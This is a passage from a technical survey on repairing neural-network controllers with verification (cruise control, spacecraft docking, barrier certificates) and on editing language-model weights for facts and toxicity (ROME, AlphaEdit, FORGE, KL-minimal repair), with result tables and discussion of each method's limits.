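The method also always terminates, unlike the loops that retrain a network after each counterexample. Each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current controller, and there are only finitely many controllers. The proof assumes finitely many starting boxes, cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that finds a joint solution whenever one exists.

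ReachECO's completeness guarantee is relative to its verifier. If some controller on the same grid passes the verifier's checks, ReachECO will find one that does, provided it tries every action. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". With a shorter list of actions, the guarantee covers only repairs that use actions on the list. It doesn't cover safe controllers that can't be certified because the boxes are too coarse.

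ReachECO does not guarantee the smallest repair, which is NP-complete to find even in finite games. The solver searches for the actions closest to the old ones but returns the best answer found so far after 60 seconds. It also begins with only the cells involved in the latest failures, so an early choice can rule out a smaller repair.

### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise-control circuits, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. It proved that the repaired circuits would stay safe forever from about 96% of the states where the gap was under 100 metres and closing but safety was still possible. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mostly because they avoided crashes, which carry a large penalty.

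The table compares ReachECO with other methods. "Fine-tuning" means retraining the old controller until it passes verification, using the failed states with full braking as the target, plus safe examples from the old controller. The mean change refers to the controller's output, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Controller | Knows the losing set | Certified | States changed | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
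| ReachECO | circuit | yes | yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning | circuit | yes | yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning | ReLU network | yes | yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | ReLU network | yes | no | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | circuit | no | yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | ReLU network | no | no | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The two methods that repaired circuits with a known losing set are the most comparable. Of these, ReachECO changed far less and took 2 seconds instead of 25. Fine-tuning did better on the ReLU network, where its mean change equaled ReachECO's but was spread over many more states. The network needed less correction than the circuits because it crashed in 12.7% of runs before the repair, compared with an average of 24.6% for the circuits.

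REASSURE repaired the same network, so that also helps to explain why its change was small. Nobody has shown that the patched network is safe in the closed loop, because the verifier used for ReLU networks can't handle its architecture. The patch may well be good, but an owner who needs a certificate would have to find another verifier first.

STLGym fine-tunes a controller with a reward for keeping its distance. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times and tested the controller at ten points in each run. Each time, the controller still crashed in some tests that started close to the losing set, so none of the controllers could have passed verification. These starts are the hardest, so the crashes don't show that the controllers would crash often in ordinary driving.

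Using the losing set also saves time. For gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds if it recorded no losing states, 29 seconds if it learned them as it ran, and 3 seconds if it had the exact set from the start. In a run without the exact set, the repairs still clustered near the set's boundary, where the controller had been braking too late.

### Failed certification without a crash

The second test is a docking spacecraft whose speed limit falls as it approaches. In a 2025 competition, no verification tool certified the full set of starting states. ReachECO certified three circuits for a larger set of starting states, following the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docked. It changed no cells in one circuit, 5 in another, and 3,309 in the third, which had broken the speed limit in about a quarter of runs.

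Kresse and colleagues point out that the 3,309 changed cells are less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. This figure understates the repair because the changed cells are mainly around the dock, where every successful run ends. A measure weighted by visits could be much larger. The patch also needed 6,400 lookup tables, almost as many as the controller itself uses. A simpler patch, covering every safe cell from which the spacecraft might break the limit, would have needed at least 120,000.

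The third test uses a car that steers around two obstacles. The car had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward pass found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. Some of the changed cells lie in places that the simulated runs almost never visited.

Kresse and colleagues leave open which of two explanations is correct. The car may have had a rare fault. A controller that crashes in 0.3% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash, and tests could easily miss a fault confined to a tiny set of starting states. Alternatively, the collision may be an artifact of the boxes the verifier uses to enclose the car's possible positions. When the car's heading is uncertain, these positions form a slanted, curved shape. The smallest upright box around that shape has corners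 the car can't reach, but the verifier treats them as real positions in the next step. Kresse and colleagues describe their enclosures as relatively coarse, so this explanation is plausible too.

An owner could split the suspicious boxes into smaller ones, or search them for a run that crashes. A single crash would prove that the fault was real, but finding none would not settle the question. Here, whether the fault is real matters little to an owner who needs a certificate, because the repair is small either way. With a coarser verifier or a larger system, false alarms could lead to extensive changes to a policy that was already safe.

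### Protecting the starting states that already succeed

ReachECO is designed to make the controller safe from every starting state it is given. That may be impossible for a network of fixed size, and weight changes that make the controller safe from some starting states can make it unsafe from others. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a healthcare robot that reaches a patient in time from everywhere except the kitchen. Repairing its behavior from the kitchen is of little use if it then fails from the living room.

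They divide the starting states into small regions and try to repair as many failing regions as possible while keeping every region the verifier has already certified. The old controller meets this condition, so the problem always has a solution. The controller must still succeed from the certified regions, but its behaviour there can change. For example, the robot may take a completely different route from the living room as long as it arrives in time.

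Their algorithm, ISAR, simulates 100 starting states from each region and gives each run a score $\rho$, which is positive if the run meets the specification. For an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe, $\rho$ is the smallest distance to either limit during the run. To repair a region, ISAR looks for weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F} \rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} \log \rho(s),$$

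where $F$ contains the region's failing samples, $P$ contains the samples from protected regions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected run approaches failure, which steers the search away from such weights.

The search adds random noise to all the weights and keeps the result if the objective improves. To escape dead ends, it sometimes keeps a worse result, but never one that makes a protected sample fail. After each successful repair, the newly repaired regions become protected too. A verifier checks all the regions before the first repair and after the last one.

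The search protects only the samples, so a certified region could fail the final check. Lu and colleagues report that this never happened in their two tests, one with the underwater vehicle and one with a car that must climb out of a valley within 110 seconds. The table gives the number of regions in each category.

| Task and repair | Certified | No failure found, not certified | Failure found | Certified regions lost |
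|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | |
| Vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 |
| Vehicle, no protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 |
| Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | |
| Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 |
| Car, no protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 |

Lu and colleagues report that ISAR repaired 81.4% of the vehicle's failing regions and 23.5% of the car's. They counted a region as repaired when 100 samples no longer showed a failure. The number of certified regions for the vehicle rose only from 141 to 173, so most of its repairs are unproven.

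Protecting the regions that were already certified had no drawback for the vehicle. For the car, the search without this protection repaired 189 regions instead of 123 and ended with more certified regions in total, although 29 of the original ones lost their certification. An owner who wants as many safe starting states as possible would prefer that result, but an owner whose system already operates in those 29 regions would not.

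ISAR doesn't protect regions that pass every sample but lack a certificate. The car had 11 such regions before the repair. The published counts imply that 10 of them contained failures afterwards, because 410 regions failed after the repair and only 400 of those were among the 523 that had failed before it. Protecting these regions too can reduce the risk, but it would leave the search less freedom.

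### Repairing the proof when a new obstacle appears

A controller that was safe at deployment may need repair because its surroundings have changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a new, permanent obstacle appears and the original proof of safety no longer applies. Its method repairs the proof and the policy together.

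The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state $x$, the next state $x'$ satisfies $B(x') \le \lambda B(x)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If $B$ is not positive now, the last condition keeps it from becoming positive at the next step, so the system never becomes unsafe. A certificate, like a known losing set, lets us check single steps instead of whole runs. In the cruise-control example, $B = v^2/200 - p$ works while the gap is closing. With a gap of 21 metres closing at 60 metres per second, $B = -3$. Full braking keeps $B$ at −3, while failing to brake raises it to 3.

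When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it, by default extending twice the obstacle's size in each direction. The old policy and certificate stay unchanged outside the box. Inside it, the system needs a local policy and a local certificate that is positive on the obstacle. A run that crosses the edge of the box switches certificates, so a final check uses reachability analysis to confirm that the two certificates are compatible wherever the system can cross.

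The repair starts with the policy and certificate from an earlier region. It first changes only the last layer of the certificate, because this takes the least computation. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find suitable values. The program checks the conditions on a grid of points, with a margin large enough to cover the states between them. If this fails, the method adjusts the policy by gradient descent and solves the linear program again after each change. If that also fails, it retrains both networks inside the box.

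Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. They compared it with retraining a policy and certificate for the whole state space, measuring times in seconds.

| Problem | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, fifth obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 | 15 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 50 | 11 | 1,310 |
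| Mountain Car | 322 | 29 | 1,114 |
| Pendulum | 932 | 84 | failed within 2 hours |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Full retraining succeeded in only three, so the reported average speed-up of 17.3 times is based on three ratios, ranging from 3.5 to 26. For the first obstacle in Mountain Car and Pendulum, the method had to retrain both networks inside the box. Repairs for later obstacles there were quick only when they started from an earlier local repair, because adapting the original certificate failed every time. In B1 and B2, repairs for the third to fifth obstacles were just as quick when they started from the original certificate.

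Lv and colleagues tested how the size of the box affects repair by varying how far it extended for one obstacle in each of the four problems. At 60% of the default margin, repair failed in all four, presumably because the system had too little room to avoid the obstacle. At 140%, the two harder problems needed local retraining, which took 403 and 863 seconds. An owner may have to try several sizes.

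Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield over 200 runs of each system. With three new obstacles in B1, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. The shield uses more computing time with every run, so repair is the better choice for an obstacle that stays, though the shield may use less time if the obstacle soon disappears. The system also needs other protection while the repair is running, since even the fastest repair took more than ten seconds.

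This method preserves behaviour by limiting where the policy changes. It doesn't minimise how much the policy changes inside the box, since the linear program measures only how far the certificate is from meeting its conditions. After five obstacles, average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the system now has to go around the obstacles.

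### Dimension, horizon and model accuracy

The systems in these tests have two to four state variables. The docking controller divides each of its four variables into 162 intervals, which gives about 690 million cells. Six variables would give about 18 trillion. ReachECO examines only the cells that the system might reach, but their number also tends to grow quickly with the number of variables. The grid of points that Lv and colleagues use has the same problem. ISAR avoids a grid during its search, but its verifier took over half an hour for each region in the car problem, or about 12 hours for all 900 regions on 40 processors.

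Long delays between a mistake and its consequences also require more computation. If ReachECO tries 11 actions at each step, there are 285 billion sequences of 11 steps, even before counting the different outcomes each action might have. Without the losing set, it needed searches at least that deep for gaps of up to 100 metres. Kresse and colleagues therefore let it try only full braking. For the spacecraft, they supplied a backup controller that proposed one action at a time. Both shortcuts require someone to know in advance what a safe response looks like, and a less suitable proposal could make the repair larger or prevent the search from finding a repair.

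These proofs, too, hold only for the model. The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front never brakes and that the following car's brakes have exactly their stated strength. If the brakes were 10% weaker, a car closing at 60 metres per second would need 20 metres to brake instead of 18, so a certified controller that starts braking at 19 metres would crash. The smallest repairs leave no margin for such errors because they keep the old behaviour until the last moment the model allows. An owner may therefore prefer to enlarge the losing set, even though this changes the policy more.

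Lv and colleagues' method does not handle errors in the model or in obstacle detection, although they suggest enlarging the unsafe region when the size of the error is known. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* repairs the policy and its certificate for systems with unknown dynamics, using observations of the running system. Monitoring can show that a certificate is wrong on observed runs, but without a model or further assumptions it can't prove that the certificate holds on all other runs.

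## Direct weight edits to large language models

A language model also works in a closed loop, because every word it produces becomes part of its next input. But researchers have no equation for how a user will reply and no formal definition of a harmful sentence, so they use lists of prompts in place of a formal specification. They change a few weight matrices to get the answers they want on one list, then test the model on others. They developed most of these methods to correct facts and later adapted them to harmful output.

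### Prompts in place of a specification

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built a test set called CounterFact that researchers still use. Each of its 21,919 records asks for one false fact, such as that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. False facts make a harder test because the model starts by giving them a low probability. A typical record contains:

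- one prompt for the edit itself;
- two paraphrases, whose answers should also change;
- ten neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, whose answers should stay the same.

The scores on these prompts are efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The first two measure how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and specificity measures how often the old answer is still more probable on neighbourhood prompts. A model that chose between the two answers at random would score about 50% on all three. A model can score 100% on efficacy without ever producing the new answer if some other answer is always more probable than both.

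### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran it on 1,000 true statements, then again with noise in the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time. Restoring one middle-layer state at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each word separately.

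The feed-forward part of a layer computes a vector $k$ from the current state, multiplies it by a matrix $W$, and adds the result to the state. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $v = Wk$ as the value stored under it. In this view, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves what the model has learned about the tower.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and suppose that $W$ is the best least-squares fit between these keys and their values. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ that gives one chosen key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$. Because $W$ is already the best fit, the edit increases the squared error by exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$. The least disruptive edit solves

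$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta K\|^2 = \sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)k_* = v_*.$$

This is the repair template with a distance that measures how much the layer's output changes on ordinary text. With $C = KK^\top$ and a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the minimum satisfies $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\Delta$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to meet the constraint gives the formula for ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing:

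$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The factor $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction to the stored value, and $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines which keys receive it. Since $C$ is large in directions ordinary text uses heavily, its inverse shifts the edit towards directions ordinary text rarely uses. The denominator scales the edit so that $k_*$ receives the whole correction.

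The output for any other key $k$ receives the same correction multiplied by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k \,/\, k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. If the key for another Seattle building overlaps with the key for the Space Needle, the edit also shifts the model's answer about that building's location towards Paris.

Suppose keys have two components, and ordinary text produces (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The value is a single number that must rise by 1 at the key (1, 1). The smallest edit in the L2 norm is (0.5, 0.5), which changes all five values by 0.5. ROME's edit is (0.2, 0.8), which changes four of them by 0.2 and the other by 0.8. The sum of squared changes is 1.25 for the first edit and 0.80 for ROME's.

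Meng and colleagues calculate $k_*$ by placing the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the keys. They use gradient descent to find a $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

They tested 7,500 separate edits on GPT-2 XL:

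| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with an L∞ limit on the weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning with an L∞ limit on the weight change protected neighbouring facts, but the model often failed to apply the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both measures, which suggests that a distance based on the statistics of other keys works better than one based only on the size of the weight change. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, a drawback that these scores don't capture.

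### Projecting edits away from preserved keys

ROME limits the change at other keys but doesn't rule it out, so small changes can add up over many edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, choose a set of keys to preserve and remove the part of each edit that would affect them. They put the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$. An edit of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves all the stored values unchanged:

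$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The edit minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ contains the keys from earlier edits. ROME enforces the new fact exactly and minimises the disturbance to others. AlphaEdit forbids disturbance to the preserved keys and fits the new facts as well as it can.

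This means an edit may apply only part of the intended correction. If the first edit contains a single fact, it applies a share $q/(1+q)$ of the correction, where $q$ is the squared length of $Pk_*$. A fact whose key lies almost entirely in preserved directions has a small $q$, so its value barely changes. In the two-component example, preserving (1, 0) leaves $q = 1$, so the value at (1, 1) rises by only 0.5, half the correction.

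The guarantee covers the edited layer's output at the preserved keys and at any weighted sum of them. It doesn't cover keys that point partly in other directions, which may include keys from an unfamiliar subject, another language or a long conversation. It is also approximate in practice, because with 100,000 keys in far fewer dimensions, there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all of them. Fang and colleagues therefore accept directions where the eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ is at most 0.01. The squared changes in output at the preserved keys can then total as much as 0.01 times the squared size of the edit.

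Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 64.4% for ROME and 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once. But specificity with AlphaEdit fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts changed to the wrong answer despite the projection. On ZsRE, another test set, the corresponding score rose slightly, from 31.9% to 32.6%. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE is insensitive to such damage, because it checks randomly chosen facts and the damage is most likely among neighbours.

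*CrispEdit* (2026) protects the model's capabilities instead of a list of keys. It restricts edits to low-curvature directions, in which a small step hardly affects the model's performance on a set of examples. Curvature is a local measure, so this protection is weaker for large edits.

### Thousands of successive edits

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalisation and specificity after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000 edits. Each table cell gives efficacy, then specificity, on CounterFact.

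| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8%, 89.5% | 99.3%, 69.0% | 49.0%, 49.5% | 69.4%, 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2%, 87.1% | 97.5%, 66.5% | 48.2%, 46.7% | 47.5%, 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1%, 78.1% | 99.5%, 66.1% | 49.2%, 51.3% | 48.5%, 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 15.7%, 83.4% | 99.8%, 75.7% | 48.3%, 51.4% | 97.8%, 62.2% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored about the same as random guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. A space with $m$ free directions can hold at most $m$ independent keys with arbitrary new values, and the penalty for disturbing earlier edits leaves less room each time. A full null space doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. A problem with the evaluation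 could also make the scores at 5,000 edits unreliable.

Llama 3 8B's score on a broad set of exam questions also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the course of 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, stayed steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. A long series of factual corrections can therefore weaken safety behaviour even when none of the corrections concerns safety.

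The edited models also produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when their efficacy was still about 99%. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Either way, scores that compare the probabilities of two short answers would not have revealed the problem. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) cites evidence that tests with short and long outputs can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of editing.

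AlphaEdit's efficacy varies by architecture. After 2,000 edits, it was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, but 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers before adding it to the state, which may invalidate the assumption that a change in the stored value reaches the state unaltered.

### Connected facts and rules

If a model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France and include it in a list of Paris landmarks, but ROME's constraint doesn't require either. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about landmarks in a city. This is because the edit acts on the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt about Paris doesn't necessarily produce a similar key.

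An edited model may also produce false details that fit the new fact. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model generated text saying that Curie had invented the first vaccine and worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister. The edit was specific, since it left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged. But an edit that corrects a real error could likewise lead the model to produce false details around a true statement.

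CounterFact's three main scores don't test such consequences. Fang and colleagues point to MQuAKE, a test set of questions that require chaining several facts together. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) tries to edit the rules of inference. Its specification is a list of logic problems, each with premises, a goal and the correct verdict, and the edited model must also keep its previously correct predictions. This is closer to what is needed for repairing a safety rule, since an owner who corrects a rule wants its conclusions to change too.

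### Provable repair of transformers

ROME resembles the provable weight edits for smaller networks, as both minimise a norm under linear constraints. Sotoudeh and Thakur constrain the network's final output, so a solution guarantees the right answer on every listed input. ROME instead constrains the value at one layer for an averaged key. Even the edited fact needs testing, because a real prompt produces a slightly different key and ROME finds the target value by gradient descent, with no proof that it leads to the right answer.

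Some provable methods cover a whole region of inputs, but no comparable region contains all the paraphrases of a question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

Researchers have applied formal repair to transformers, the architecture behind language models. According to *RepTran* (2026), an earlier method for image transformers, by Nawas and colleagues, edits only the final layer. In a text classifier with two classes, the final layer may have only 2 × 768 weights. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights.

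A nonlinear activation follows this layer, so WARP uses a linear approximation of the effect of a weight change. A quadratic program then finds a small change that gives every faulty input a safety margin and preserves the answers on a second list of inputs. WARP recalculates the approximation at the new weights and repeats until every repair succeeds. The final check runs the actual network on the listed inputs, so an error in the approximation can't produce a false certificate for them.

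Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on two classifiers, DistilBERT and BERT, using texts that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. When WARP repaired DistilBERT's judgements of whether a review is positive, it fixed all 108 listed errors and preserved all 800 listed correct answers. Accuracy on altered texts outside the list rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, but accuracy on 2,000 ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary accuracy fell from 99.2% to 83.8%. Without the list of correct answers to preserve, general accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

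WARP also certifies a radius within which the model's answer can't change. The radius applies to the vector entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't show which rewordings of the input leave the answer unchanged. Tao and Thakur similarly edited BERT to resist small changes to its input.

Researchers have also applied formal methods to generative models, though for a narrow kind of property. Tao and Thakur edited Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B to constrain scores that estimate how much each word contributed to the model's answer. For 100 sentences whose sentiment the small model misclassified, they required its scores to match those of a larger model within a tolerance. The edits satisfied every constraint, while fine-tuning satisfied at most 53%. Accuracy on other sentences went from 60.6% to 60.7% for Llama and from 85.9% to 88.2% for Qwen. The edits took 9 and 28 minutes. The guarantee covers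 the listed sentences and the scores for one answer token, and does not extend to longer replies.

### Edits against toxic output

Harmful output is harder to edit than a fact. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) notes that fact editors use a named subject to find the weights to change, but a harmful request may not name one. It also warns of over-editing, in which detoxification damages general abilities. A toxic continuation also has no single correct replacement.

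Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, address these difficulties by using a program that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The repair works on one prompt at a time:

1. The model writes a continuation, always choosing the token with the highest score, until the text's toxicity exceeds 0.1.
2. FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn and selects the one whose removal lowers toxicity most.
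3. It tries the model's 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position and divides them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. It edits the weights so that the best acceptable token outranks the leading toxic ones.
5. The model writes the continuation again, and FORGE reverses the edit if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

FORGE can edit the weights in two ways. The first adapts WARP's quadratic program to the output matrix, which turns the model's final state into a score for each token. As in other last-layer edits, the constraints are exactly linear as long as the final state stays fixed. They also preserve the model's preferred tokens on neutral prompts and at positions FORGE has already repaired. The second adapts AlphaEdit and changes the middle and later feed-forward layers.

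Hsu and colleagues repaired the models using a few dozen prompts and tested them on 1,886 others that mention gender and sex. The table gives the reduction in average toxicity and then the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that learns a small, low-rank change to the weights.

| Model | FORGE, output matrix | FORGE, null space | LoRA |
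|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 70.9%, 7.4% | 91.4%, 3.1% | 67.8%, 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.5%, 6.9% | 71.6%, 0.4% | 46.7%, 108.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.1%, 6.3% | 70.5%, 0.1% | 58.5%, 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87.3%, 20.4% | 88.0%, 20.0% | 32.4%, 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.9%, 11.9% | 93.7%, 10.5% | 18.8%, 187.6% |

The edits transferred well to unseen prompts of the same kind. They also reduced a measure of bias, the differences in toxicity between demographic groups, by 70% to 99.5%. Much of this reduction follows from the lower toxicity, because cutting every group's toxicity by 80% would also cut this measure by 80%. The same toxicity scorer guided the edits and evaluated the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the scorer's errors.

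The comparison probably overstates FORGE's advantage, because a model's owner would have stopped fine-tuning much earlier than Hsu and colleagues did. They stopped only when the measure of bias stopped improving, so a run could continue long after the model had lost the ability to write normal text. Fine-tuning all the weights increased perplexity by between 407% and 29,620%, so those models had lost that ability.

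To explain why different versions of FORGE worked better on different models, Hsu and colleagues switched off feed-forward layers and measured how much toxicity fell. In Llama 3.2 1B, the layer most responsible for toxicity was about two thirds of the way through, within the range that the null-space version edits. In Qwen2.5 3B, it was near the output, where the other version acts. This test could help a model's owner choose where to edit, but Hsu and colleagues report it for only two models.

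FORGE's certificates give limited protection. The output-matrix version guarantees that the acceptable token scores at least 0.1 higher than the selected toxic ones, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token won't choose any of them. But many deployed models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and with standard settings, a score difference of 0.1 leaves a toxic token up to 90% as probable as the acceptable one. The certificate also holds only for the specific preceding text, so it doesn't apply if a conversation reaches the same point through different text.

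The certificate for the whole continuation allows toxicity to rise by 0.02 with each accepted edit. FORGE makes up to 15 edits for a prompt, so the total rise could be 0.30, three times the threshold that triggers a repair. Toxicity fell in the experiments, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. An owner could require the toxicity for each prompt to end below the threshold, and could test each edit on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The second check appears in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), where a model edits a damaged copy of itself and the framework tests the result once on reserved problems before the model decides whether to submit it.

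Edits that work on one set of toxic prompts may not work under other conditions. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found that editing can reduce toxic output in particular settings, but that its effectiveness depends heavily on the model, the number of attacks and the language.

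## Fine-tuning a policy while limiting how far it moves

A closed-form edit calculates new weights in one step, from conditions on a single layer. Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually, using the model's outputs to evaluate each step, so an owner can limit drift in the outputs as well as in the weights. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence. For a simple safety limit, we can calculate exactly which policy meets the limit while staying closest to the old one, and compare the approximate methods used in practice against it.

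### The smallest repair in KL divergence

Suppose a policy $\pi$ responds to one fixed prompt and gives output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$. Its outputs are unsafe with probability $u$, and the specification allows at most $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence of a repaired policy $\pi'$ from the old one is

$$\text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi'(y) \ln \frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Let $u'$ be the repaired policy's probability of an unsafe output. Grouping the outputs into unsafe ones ($U$) and safe ones ($S$) splits the sum into

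$$\Big[u' \ln \frac{u'}{u} + (1-u') \ln \frac{1-u'}{1-u}\Big] + u'\,\text{KL}(\pi'_U \| \pi_U) + (1-u')\,\text{KL}(\pi'_S \| \pi_S),$$

where $\pi_U$ and $\pi_S$ are the old policy's distributions within each group. The last two terms are never negative, and they vanish if the repair keeps the proportions within each group. The bracket grows as $u'$ falls further below $u$, so the smallest repair stops at $u' = \varepsilon$. It multiplies the probability of every unsafe output by $\varepsilon/u$ and that of every safe output by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-u)$.

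With $u = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors are 0.25 and 1.031. The KL divergence is $0.01 \ln 0.25 + 0.99 \ln 1.031 \approx 0.017$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

After the repair with the smallest KL divergence, a safe output that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as an advantage over other ways of enforcing a constraint, because it doesn't distort the model's behavior within the constraint. Under the distance $W$, moving 0.03 of probability from unsafe outputs to a single stock refusal counts as the same amount of change as spreading it over all the safe outputs. If the refusal previously had probability 0.01, moving the 0.03 to it gives a KL divergence of 0.042, two and a half times that of the smallest repair.

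A theorem in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) covers more general requirements that fix the average of one or more measured quantities. The closest distribution that meets them is unique, and we get it by multiplying each old probability by an exponential factor and then rescaling so that the total is 1. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) derives the same form with Lagrange multipliers. For the 1% limit, the factor is 1 for safe outputs and $e^{-\lambda}$ for unsafe ones, with $\lambda \approx 1.42$.

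If no unsafe outputs are allowed, the smallest repair deletes them and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which changes the policy by 0.041 nats. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) aims for this result one token at a time.

A policy can lose a behaviour entirely even when the divergence is small. Dropping a useful output that used to appear 1% of the time would add only 0.010 nats, less than the repair itself adds. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 1% would add 0.082 nats. This direction of KL divergence penalises new behaviour much more than the loss of rare behaviour, so it is a poor fit when the owner values a response reserved for emergencies.

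### Why a trained policy only comes close

A network can't usually apply these factors exactly, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. It also writes one token at a time, while the factors apply to whole replies. Suppose 40% of the old replies begin with "Sure", and these include all the unsafe ones. The smallest repair lowers the probability of "Sure" only to 38.1%, because most replies that begin with it are safe. To give every token the right probability, the network would have to predict how likely each partial reply is to end up unsafe.

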